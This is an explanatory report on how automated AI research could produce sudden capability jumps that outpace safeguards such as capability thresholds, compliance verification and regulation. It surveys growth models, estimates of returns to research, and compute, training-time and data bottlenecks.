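# Sudden capability jumps from automated AI research and the safeguards they could defeat at once

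## What a sudden capability jump is and what it threatens

A sudden capability jump is a gain in AI abilities that is far above the earlier trend and arrives faster than safeguards can respond. Companies and governments have some safeguards in place and are preparing others. AI developers promise stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Researchers and diplomats work on agreements to limit AI development and on ways to check compliance. Analysts estimate which company or country is ahead, and legislators pass laws that regulators enforce. These safeguards should back each other up, so that if a developer misjudges its own model, a regulator may still step in. But they all work only if people have time to notice a change, decide how to respond and act.

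That time may be shrinking, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. Better AI speeds up the research, which yields still better AI sooner. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of this cycle leaves people less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next one.

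### The basic terms

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems, such as writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and testing the results. AI has contributed to it in small ways for years. For example, Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's calculation.

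Compute means either the hardware that developers use to train and run AI or the amount of calculation it performs, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day.

Software progress means improving AI on the same hardware, through better algorithms, data, code and training methods. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips to train in January would need about 500 by mid-May. Software matters most for a sudden jump because a company can use a better model in its research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

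Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all of AI R&D without human researchers. Developers have not reached it, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what it would mean. A model produces around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would fill a person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's ten trillion daily tokens by that number gives Chan and colleagues the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, with a margin of about tenfold either way. Frontier companies employ thousands. (The calculation rests on the assumption that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.)

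Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

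Ord traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He declined to guess how the later machines would work, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

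Current authors use I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" more narrowly. In a software intelligence explosion, automated research compresses years of AI progress into months or less, without more hardware.

### Three things that people call a jump

Suppose a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen by 15 points a year for several years. A company then finishes a model that scores 45 points above the one it finished a month earlier. This is a true break in the technical trend. Nobody, inside or outside the company, could have predicted the gain from the earlier scores alone.

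Now suppose that the index gains 15 points in a year, another 15 in the next six months, another 15 in three months and another 15 in six weeks. The curve has no break, and an observer with the whole record could see the intervals shorten. Yet the index gains 30 points in the last four and a half months, which would have taken two years at the original pace. Ord's mathematics supports distinguishing this case from one in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The usual growth equation for AI progress gives such a date once growth is faster than exponential, but Ord shows that other equations give growth faster than any exponential without one.

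A gain can also look sudden because outsiders saw it late. Companies use their models internally before they release them, often for months, and the public record contains only the releases. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished in July, in August–September and in September–October, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic released only the last of them, customers would get three steps of progress at once.

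In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says it is "difficult for external observers and policy makers" to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence on the ground that it could help other developers.

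The same history can look like any of the three to different observers. Judging by released models alone, Anthropic's record suggests a single step up at Claude Mythos, which it announced in spring 2026. With internal models included, the record looks like an ongoing acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement would make each release a larger step, so society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

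Late discovery, smooth acceleration and a true break call for different remedies. Better reporting would fix late discovery. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI R&D or do not specify what companies must measure. Reporting helps with a smooth acceleration only if someone acts on the early data. A true break would leave nothing to report beforehand, so only protections already in place would help. How likely such a break is remains disputed.

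For a safeguard, though, the timing of a gain matters more than the shape of the curve. A gain that takes four months may be a jump for a legislature but routine for a company's security team. The definition at the start therefore uses the time a safeguard needs rather than a number of points on an index.

### The four safeguards

Capability thresholds are stated levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. Anthropic's policy, for instance, sets one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. By the time its models reach that threshold, the company plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

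Verification means checking whether companies or countries are complying with an agreement to limit or slow AI development. If they agreed to cap the compute used in a training run, for example, inspectors would need a way to find out how much compute each party had used, and some reason to think the cap still limited what a party could build.

Estimates of how far one developer or country leads the next are usually given in months. Governments may rely on them when deciding whether a rival is dangerous or whether they can safely slow down. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

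Regulation covers the laws that bind AI developers and the agencies that enforce them. It has the longest delays of the four. Chan and colleagues write that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

### Response delay and warning time

A safeguard works in time only if its response delay is shorter than the warning time. The response delay is the time people need to notice a change, decide what to do and do it. The warning time is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the danger itself.

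A faster pace of research shortens the warning time. The speed-up is the current pace of AI progress divided by a stated earlier pace, so that a speed-up of two means two months of old progress in every month. The progress that gets through while people are still responding is then simple to work out:

progress during the delay = response delay × speed-up

If a response takes three months and progress is ten times faster, 30 months of progress at the old pace will happen before the response is in place. At that speed, according to Chan and colleagues, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In their model, progress becomes that fast within about a year and a half after full automation, if diminishing returns stay as mild as past data suggest and no other bottleneck appears.

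Suppose the first usable sign of a dangerous ability appears when the ability is still twelve months away at the old pace. The warning time is twelve months divided by the speed-up, so a safeguard with a three-month delay would be too late if progress sped up more than fourfold.

| Speed-up | Warning time | Old-pace progress during a 3-month delay | Does the response come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
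| 1 (old pace) | 12 months | 3 months | Yes, with nine months to spare |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | Yes, with three months to spare |
| 4 | 3 months | 12 months | No, it arrives together with the danger |
| 10 | about 5 weeks | 30 months | No, it is nearly two months late |

The safeguard is the same in every row. The staff are as competent at tenfold speed as at the old pace, and they follow the same procedure.

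Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research provides a real example of delay. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that its models had not reached the point of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two dates are about sixteen weeks apart. At twice the old pace, those weeks would contain more than seven months of old-pace progress, and at ten times, about three years. The example is limited because METR calls the crossing only plausible, and people inside Anthropic may have suspected it before the public could.

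The dispute continued after the review. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as evidence that the company had already met the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Time spent arguing over whether a threshold has been crossed also adds to the response delay.

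The result of this multiplication depends on the speed-up, and estimates of that vary widely. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A three-month delay could therefore let through as much progress as used to take anywhere from 3.3 to 8.7 months. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and abilities in messier work, including dangerous abilities, may not improve at the same rate.

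METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. An equal speed-up from extra chips would let through just as much progress during a single delay, but a speed-up produced by AI may keep growing. If it does, multiplying the delay by the initial speed-up understates how much progress gets through. For example, if the speed-up climbs evenly from twofold to fourfold over the three months, nine months of progress at the old pace get through, rather than six.

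The delay may also change. Chan and colleagues expect that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence, so the two might keep pace, although slow human organisations could still hold defenders back. Defence looks harder in biology. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of accelerating research will require society to face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, including decisions well outside AI policy. Some delays could grow if the same ministers, regulators and company boards have to take those decisions one at a time.

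## The feedback loop in automated AI research

How long a speed-up produced by AI can keep growing depends on whether improvements arrive faster than new ones become harder to find.

### One turn of the loop

If a company trains the first model that can do all of AI R&D, it can then use the same chips to run a great many copies of the model as researchers, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy.

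Some of the copies' findings make models cheaper to train or run, and others make them more capable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a more capable successor. A developer can often trade one kind of gain for the other, since training that needs less compute leaves more for a larger model.

If each copy of a new model needs half as much compute, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If the model is more capable, each copy gets more done. Either way, the company has more research capacity for the next model without buying more chips.

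Engineers have long benefited from a similar feedback loop, using better chips to run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. As AI does more research tasks, each software gain speeds up a larger share of the research. They estimate that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

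### Fizzle or explosion

Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show how this competes with the speedup from automation. A fixed amount of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute that a researcher needs, so after two months the hardware runs two researchers. Progress slows if each halving takes three times as many papers as the one before, but accelerates if it takes only one and a half times as many.

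| Researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The explosion happens because the number of researchers doubles at every step while the number of papers needed grows more slowly. If the papers needed also doubled, every step would take two months and growth would hold steady. If the explosion never slowed, it would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, so the toy model must stop describing reality before then.

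### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, and it doubles with any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies. L is the research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so economists usually put λ at 1 or below. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is one third, the same team progresses at half the rate once software is eight times better.

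According to Ord, the economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995. If the number of researchers (L) is fixed, growth in the equation keeps slowing because A keeps rising. Jones suggested that technology had nonetheless grown exponentially because the population had grown, and with it the supply of researchers.

Full automation changes where the researchers come from. On fixed chips, better software means proportionally more research effort, so L grows in step with A and the equation becomes:

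growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

If λ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, then β is one third and λ − β is one sixth. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/6), a rise of about 12%, so each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 20 doublings, which together take about eight times as long as the first. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, reaching that rate would take about three years. Software would by then be a million times better than at the start, which may be more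 than fixed hardware allows.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling of software takes one month and progress then slows, with r at 0.7. The first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes roughly 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this may be similar to a recent year's combined gains from software, hardware and extra spending, except that it would start from systems already able to automate AI research. With r at 3, the same gain takes about ten weeks.

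### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so researchers infer it from past human research. When effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. An r of 1.4 for that field means research effort was doubling about every 13 months.

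The figure of 1.4 for computer vision comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which gives a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider the vision estimate more relevant to frontier AI than the others. They raise it to between 1 and 4 because it leaves out new abilities and the improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' hardware was also increasing.

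Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. All three are above 1, which favours acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide, and two extend below 1, one as low as 0.38, so in those two fields it is quite possible that the feedback loop fizzles out.

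The data are also poor proxies for the quantities in the equation. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the distinct authors who published in each field. If a field also drew ideas from a neighbouring field whose workforce was growing faster, true effort grew faster than the count, and r is lower than estimated. A slower-growing neighbour would have the opposite effect. They measured software progress by training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a model.

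Growing compute is a further complication. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress in the record may therefore have needed bigger machines as well as better ideas, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments would now add more than further study of the same record.

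In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times to fit a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Their final number therefore depends heavily on judgement.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also gives abler models | 2.8 |
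| Up, for fine-tuning, better tools and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Down, because researchers will have used up easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments is larger than 0.2, the margin by which the final estimate exceeds 1. Without the second upward adjustment, for instance, the estimate would be about 0.8, and the central forecast would be that progress slows instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation.

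### How fast the loop could run

Chan and colleagues forecast that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace passes ten times its starting level during the ninth doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take about 17 months.

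In this calculation r is 1.39, slightly lower than in the worked case above, yet progress reaches the tenfold pace in less than half the time. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Estimates of r are therefore of little use for predicting speed without a value for λ.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to accept. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, while Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's equation. It would also mean that 900 times as much research labour makes progress more than 10,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues do not get this result because they start from today's pace and leave out any burst of progress when the automated workforce first arrives. The 17 months are best read as an illustration of compounding, which the λ probably makes too fast.

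Davidson and Houlden include the initial burst from full automation, which they define as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. They hold compute for experiments fixed and give it the same weight as labour. In their formula, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only about 2.8, because parallel researchers get in each other's way. Together, the two effects make progress about 15 times as fast.

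Their simulation has three main inputs:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This is lower than the formula and most of their survey evidence suggest, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easier improvements.
- **Returns to research.** The simulation starts with r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and r then falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.
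- **Distance to the limit.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before fixed hardware allows no more. At recent rates, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 FLOP, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore cut that by about four orders of magnitude. They then guess how much further AI could go with more data, better data and a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

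Researchers simulated a software intelligence explosion many times with different inputs. They estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These figures count total progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Because only software improves in the simulation, it takes six years' worth of software gains to equal three years of total progress. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

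With their median inputs, the initial burst makes software progress eight times faster, and the feedback afterwards raises the pace by only about another sixth before r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Three years of progress fit into about ten months, almost entirely because of the burst. The 60% estimate therefore does not depend mainly on a runaway loop. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still expect several years of progress in one year, provided the extra labour gives a large enough initial push.

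The burst is sharp partly because the simulation introduces full automation all at once. In another version, Davidson and Houlden let the speed-up build over five years. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year barely changes, but the chance of fitting in ten years of progress rises from 17% to 32%. They attribute the rise to that version's higher r and more distant limit.

Davidson is an author of the toy model, the simulation and the tenfold calculation, and all three draw on Epoch AI's published estimates of r. The agreement among these forecasts that acceleration is plausible is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

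### How long each turn takes

If r is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but he asks what it would require. His answer depends on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes, for example to design and train a successor. The equation models improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps.

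Growth can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many turns of the loop fit in before it. If the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, all the turns together take a year, so infinite growth within a year is at least possible on paper. If the turns instead take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the turn), their total length has no upper limit. Only finitely many turns then happen before any date, so growth stays finite however much each turn adds.

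Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. If they settle at some minimum, the gain per generation determines the shape of growth. A fixed amount per generation gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Growth levels off if the gains shrink so quickly that their sum has a limit, or if ability reaches a ceiling set by the hardware, the algorithms or the training data.

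In the path Ord finds plausible, AI shortens each turn of the loop, so progress accelerates beyond its human pace. Once the turns cannot get any shorter, growth continues as a steady but much faster exponential, then flattens as AI nears a ceiling. A minimum time per turn would rule out infinite growth but would not make progress manageable. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

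Ord's analysis also implies that early measurements can't show whether growth will ever reach infinity without strong assumptions about the equation for growth, because the answer depends on the whole future path. For example, if monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would stay finite at every date, even though the early figures may look like the start of a run to infinity. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, because these show how much more the feedback loop can speed up.

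### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats research effort as the only input, leaving out training data, the months that a training run takes, and the compute that experiments use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The simplified form, with A in place of L, also assumes that AI already does all the research, so it cannot describe the years in which people still do part of it. But the equation also ignores the new chips that companies would almost certainly keep buying, which would speed up progress.

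The model's single number for software, A, can measure either efficiency or ability. If A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, doubling it gives exactly twice as many copies. If A measures ability, nobody knows how many copies a given gain is worth, since a very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one outstanding one. Ord points out that the usual version, built on efficiency, describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Even unlimited labour might not make AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance could stall on tasks where it can't.

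The evidence for the form of the equation is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson cite the steady fall in the cost of transistors and solar panels as production and research grew, and the roughly constant economic growth of the twentieth century, when the number of researchers rose exponentially. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year. Applying them to a doubling every month is a large extrapolation.

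Davidson and Houlden also leave out people's decisions, assuming that the company never pauses to understand its results, check their safety or assess the legal risk. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might restrain AI research when progress feels too fast and ease the restraints when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth could then stay near a steady rate even if the value of r would otherwise lead to an explosion or a fizzle.

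## What could slow the feedback

Full automation would supply a huge amount of research labour, but a shortage of data, training time or compute for experiments could still slow progress. Each addition to that labour may also contribute less than the one before.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. Full automation would multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips, so most of the extra labour would be wasted if they all had to wait for the same hardware. Research would still speed up if they could make up for scarce hardware by designing better experiments.

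The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps output. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding compute does not increase output.

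The table shows research output as a multiple of its starting level, assuming that compute and labour have equal weight in research and the company's compute stays fixed.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 and the two are weighted equally, adding labour while compute stays fixed can at most double output. If compute's weight were a tenth instead of half, output could rise almost tenfold. Complementarity between the two therefore rules out a runaway loop but may still allow a large one-off gain. The square roots in Davidson and Houlden's formula correspond to σ = 1, where there is no such ceiling.

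Whitfill and Wu find that the condition for accelerating progress depends on σ. If σ is above 1, compute drops out of the condition and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans would eventually set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

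They then estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Researchers became much more expensive relative to compute over that decade, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. The shift was large enough to give a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models grow. They estimated how many near-frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

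The price of research compute fell in one version and rose in the other. Suppose a unit of calculation becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become 1,000 times larger. An experiment at frontier scale then costs 100 times as much. In both versions, wages took a shrinking share of research spending while compute took a growing one. This means companies are substituting towards compute if it is getting cheaper, but evidently can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

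Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The frontier-experiment version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

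Which version applies depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. If a researcher can test an idea with a thousandth of the frontier compute, the company can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier-scale experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed saving like this does not affect whether progress runs away, because it raises the number of experiments only once, while the labour keeps growing. Better algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for the small test and the full run in the same proportion. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

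Chan and colleagues think small experiments could plausibly be used to predict results at larger scales, since human researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works as scale keeps increasing. For example, a small test would have understated the transformer's value.

The chips used for experiments also have to run the automated researchers and train their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, running models and training as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can weaken the feedback loop. A company short of compute for experiments could move chips from its AI researchers, but the gain is limited. If experiments now use a quarter of the chips, moving all the rest would quadruple the chips for experiments.

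### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers does not shorten a run that has already begun. If a company spends three months on research and then three on training, infinitely fast research would only cut the cycle from six months to three. Training runs may therefore set a minimum length for this cycle, which Ord calls the generation time.

Developers can get around the wait for a new main training run by giving a finished model further training on particular tasks or better tools. This progress is harder for outsiders to see, because a company can make a model much more capable internally without producing a successor to announce.

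Developers can also reduce the compute that training requires. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, a 13-week run shrinks to about six and a half weeks after one halving. A company can use that saving to get an equally capable model sooner or to train a better one in the same 13 weeks, but not both.

The faster software improves, the better this workaround gets. At ten times today's pace, the halving would take about two weeks. A company that started the 13-week run at once would finish in week 13. If it waited four weeks and used the improved methods, it could train the same model in just over three weeks and finish in week 8. Faster progress could therefore shorten the training runs that would otherwise slow it, provided that the improved methods work at full scale and the company can find them without large experiments. Chan and colleagues know of no direct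 evidence on how far either workaround can go.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and examples from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will probably not add new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. Expert examples may also run short, because people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are.

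Developers have responded by getting models to produce their own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model can generate many problems and solutions, and the developer keeps only the ones that pass the check. Developers also build reinforcement-learning environments, where a model tries actions and earns points for good results, much as in a video game. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned this way and mastered the game in four hours of training.

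According to Transformer, smaller companies can also multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of a stronger company's model. This helps them catch up but gives the leading company nothing new to learn from.

Tasks that can be checked automatically have taken AI a long way in coding, but results in biology are harder to check. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds and repeat them millions of times. To learn whether a drug works, researchers need cells, animals and eventually patients, and the results are slow, expensive and noisy. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before they do so generally. If so, a jump could severely weaken safeguards against hacking while there was still some time to prepare those that deal with biology.

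AI research falls somewhere between the two. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who puts AI research close to mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel says AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years in every field where people can check answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He expects the same for AI research, and expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now.

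Some questions in AI research have clear answers that an AI agent can find by experiment. For example, it can learn whether a change makes training faster by trying the change. But the test may require a training run, so each round of practice uses up compute on experiments, whereas a computer can check a finished mathematical proof with little compute. Other research decisions, such as which of several directions is worth a year's work, may have no quick check.

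Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that an explosion is near, writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. Transformer also predicts that AI will probably need new paradigms before it can learn from few examples. People who expect a fast explosion reply that automated researchers would work on exactly this problem. If they succeeded, a small amount of real-world data would be enough even in biology. The data limit is therefore strongest at the start of an explosion, and nobody knows whether early gains in coding and mathematics would remove it.

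### Diminishing returns

Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. His main argument, however, is that AI's research labour adds too little to AI progress for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, and he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Roughly speaking, a loop of strength 1 sustains itself because every improvement leads to another of the same size. At a fifth of that strength, a 10% improvement leads to a further 2%, then 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%.

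Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where the number of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of what the tokens achieved. OpenAI's researchers share a limited number of chips, so they could not have run 124 times as many experiments of the same size, however useful the tokens were. Some of the extra thinking may also have gone into choosing better experiments, which would not show up in the number of experiments.

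Naam also cites OpenAI's record of how often its models need human help with research tasks, and the lack of any visible acceleration in AI progress when he wrote in September 2026. Six weeks later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. This weakens his point about acceleration, although METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on data that outsiders can't see.

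Naam disagrees less than he appears to with those who take an explosion seriously. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam's calculation describes the feedback loop in 2026, when people still did the parts of research that AI could not. The loop could get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Naam replies that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research, and he expects only a major conceptual breakthrough to overcome them. He calls his calibration tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

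In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam asks how much the millions of AI researchers would add to one another's work. He sets out several ways output can grow with team size. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.5, it takes 32 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the team adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam finds that the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents show logarithmic returns or worse when the aim is solving harder problems.

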